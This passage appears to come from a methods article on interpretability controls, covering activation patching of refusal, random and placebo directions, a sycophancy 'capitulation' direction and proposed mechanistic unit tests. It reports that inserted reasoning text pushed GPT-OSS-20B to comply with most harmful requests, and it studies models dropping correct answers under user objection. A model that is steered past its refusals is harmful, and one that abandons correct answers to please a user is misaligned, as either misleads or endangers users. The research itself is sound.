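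Reblitz-Richardson patched the content of paired requests and measured the change in refusal. In OLMo-3-7B, the patch consistently lowered refusal, by 0.083 on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sign of the change was erratic, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The same patch shifted Llama's moral judgments consistently, which suggests that the patch worked. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that refusal was saturated, since Llama had already refused 83 to 100% of these requests.

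The judgment result is good evidence that the patch worked, but it doesn't establish that saturation caused the erratic refusal results. A standard deviation of 0.31 is surprisingly large for a saturated outcome, so some other instability may have contributed. Repeating the patch on requests that the model refuses about half the time would test the saturation explanation directly.

GPT-OSS-20B refused nearly every request above a certain severity and almost none below it, which left few borderline requests to test. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text at the start of the model's reasoning. Text suggesting bad intent made the model refuse all seven harmless requests, but text suggesting innocent intent didn't make it comply with any of seven harmful ones. The model seemed able to move only toward refusal, and the bootstrap confidence interval had zero width because resampling seven identical results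 always gives the same estimate. But a true success rate of 35% would still produce zero successes in seven attempts about one time in 20. When Reblitz-Richardson tried a series of increasingly strong texts, the strongest made the model comply with six out of ten harmful requests, and with five out of ten in a replication.

### Random and placebo directions

Adding random vectors of the same length, known as an equal-norm control, shows how much of an intervention's effect comes from its size alone.

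In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used random vectors as a control in 72 cases where rewording a question caused Qwen3-32B to answer it incorrectly. They moved the last token's activation at layer 54 halfway toward its value for the original wording, which corrected 51.4% of the answers. Adding random vectors of the same length corrected 2.8%, and adding random vectors orthogonal to the shift corrected 1.6%. The size of the change evidently does not explain the improvement. The orthogonal control adds little, though, because a random vector is already almost orthogonal to the shift.

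Each correction came from the same question's successful run, so it may have carried the right answer. In a later experiment on the output of one attention block, Hu and colleagues therefore tested corrections from other questions whose correct answer had the same letter. The question's own correction repaired 16 of 37 failures, corrections from other questions repaired 10 of 148, and random ones repaired none of 148. The answer letter therefore explains only a small part of the effect. These results don't show that a single direction represents failure in general, because every correction was specific to its question.

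Comparing a steering direction with random directions can overturn a result. Reblitz-Richardson reported that steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's decisions to comply or refuse. In a later test against 20 random directions of equal length, the harmfulness direction reversed none, while the 95th percentile of the random directions' reversal rates was 61% at the lower steering strength and 83% at the higher one. The random directions pushed the model toward indecision, and many of its decisions were already close. The harmfulness direction did shift the model consistently one way, but a count of reversals doesn't measure that.

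Random vectors are a weak control when an intervention might be acting through a related concept. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examined a 270-million-parameter chess network that picks moves without searching ahead. The claimed concept was an absolute pin, in which a piece cannot legally move because moving would expose its king to attack. A probe for pins beat baselines that used the raw board, an untrained network and random labels, and patching along the pin direction changed the network's evaluation of positions.

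The study then patched along a placebo direction for a broader concept, whether a king lines up with an enemy piece that could attack along that line. At the same strength, the placebo changed the evaluation more than the pin direction did, even though the two directions were nearly orthogonal. The change in evaluation is therefore not specific to pins. But this alignment is a real feature of chess and a precondition for a pin, so the network may use both concepts. The recommended move rarely changed even when the evaluation did, so the result also depends on which output is measured.

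### Three attempts to remove capitulation

Aamir and Bin Adil computed a direction as the difference between a model's activations when it gave up a correct answer after a user objected and when it kept the answer. They counted the direction as validated only if its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70 and exceeded a threshold from shuffled labels. They then removed the direction at every layer and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

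| Model | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Switches before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC, the one in Qwen2.5-7B, had a detectable effect, reducing answer switches by about a quarter. The model was also slightly less likely than before to withdraw its answer without giving another, so it didn't become more evasive. The Llama direction passed both validation requirements but had no measurable effect, and its interval excludes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

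Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts causal relevance but its statistical significance does not. Three models are too few to establish that. Their example of a significant direction with no effect, from Qwen2.5-1.5B, is also inconclusive because its interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points. They did not test the removal of an arbitrary direction from Qwen2.5-7B, which is the comparison that would best support their positive result. Their negative control was the weak direction in the smaller Qwen model, which cannot show how Qwen2.5-7B would respond to such a removal.

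### Mechanistic unit tests

*When Circuits Are Too Broad*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, combines several such controls into four "mechanistic unit tests" for any claim that a circuit, feature or direction produces a behavior. The examples in the table apply the tests to a hypothetical claim that removing five attention heads stops a model from making verbs agree with plural subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are".

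| Test | Example | Alternative explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance rewrites | Change the nouns and sentence structure but keep the plural subject | The heads respond to particular words or a template |
| Matched negatives | Use similar sentences with "walked", which has the same form for singular and plural subjects | The heads affect verbs in general |
| Off-target damage | Measure predictions on unrelated text | Removing the heads harms the whole model |
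| Cheap baselines of equal budget | Remove five random heads, or the five with the largest outputs | Any removal of this size would have the same effect |

The last test depends on how good the simple baseline is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. Random sets are easy to beat because they rarely form a complete path from input to output. A simple ranking by activation size or gradient would be harder to beat.

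Off-target damage usually grows with the strength of an intervention, so testing at a single strength can make a method look better or worse than it is. The workshop paper therefore plots the target effect against the damage over a range of strengths, and calls the result a specificity frontier. Readers can use the plot to compare methods at equal damage rather than equal length. The evidence for the protocol so far is a controlled case study and a small pilot with distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2. In these, measuring only the target effect hid failures involving negation and particular words.

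An intervention can be specific even if its target isn't part of the model's normal computation. In the three-unit network, intervening on the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 transfers every input exactly, and there is no other behavior to damage, so it would pass specificity tests. Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely would expose the problem, because doing so has no effect on the output.
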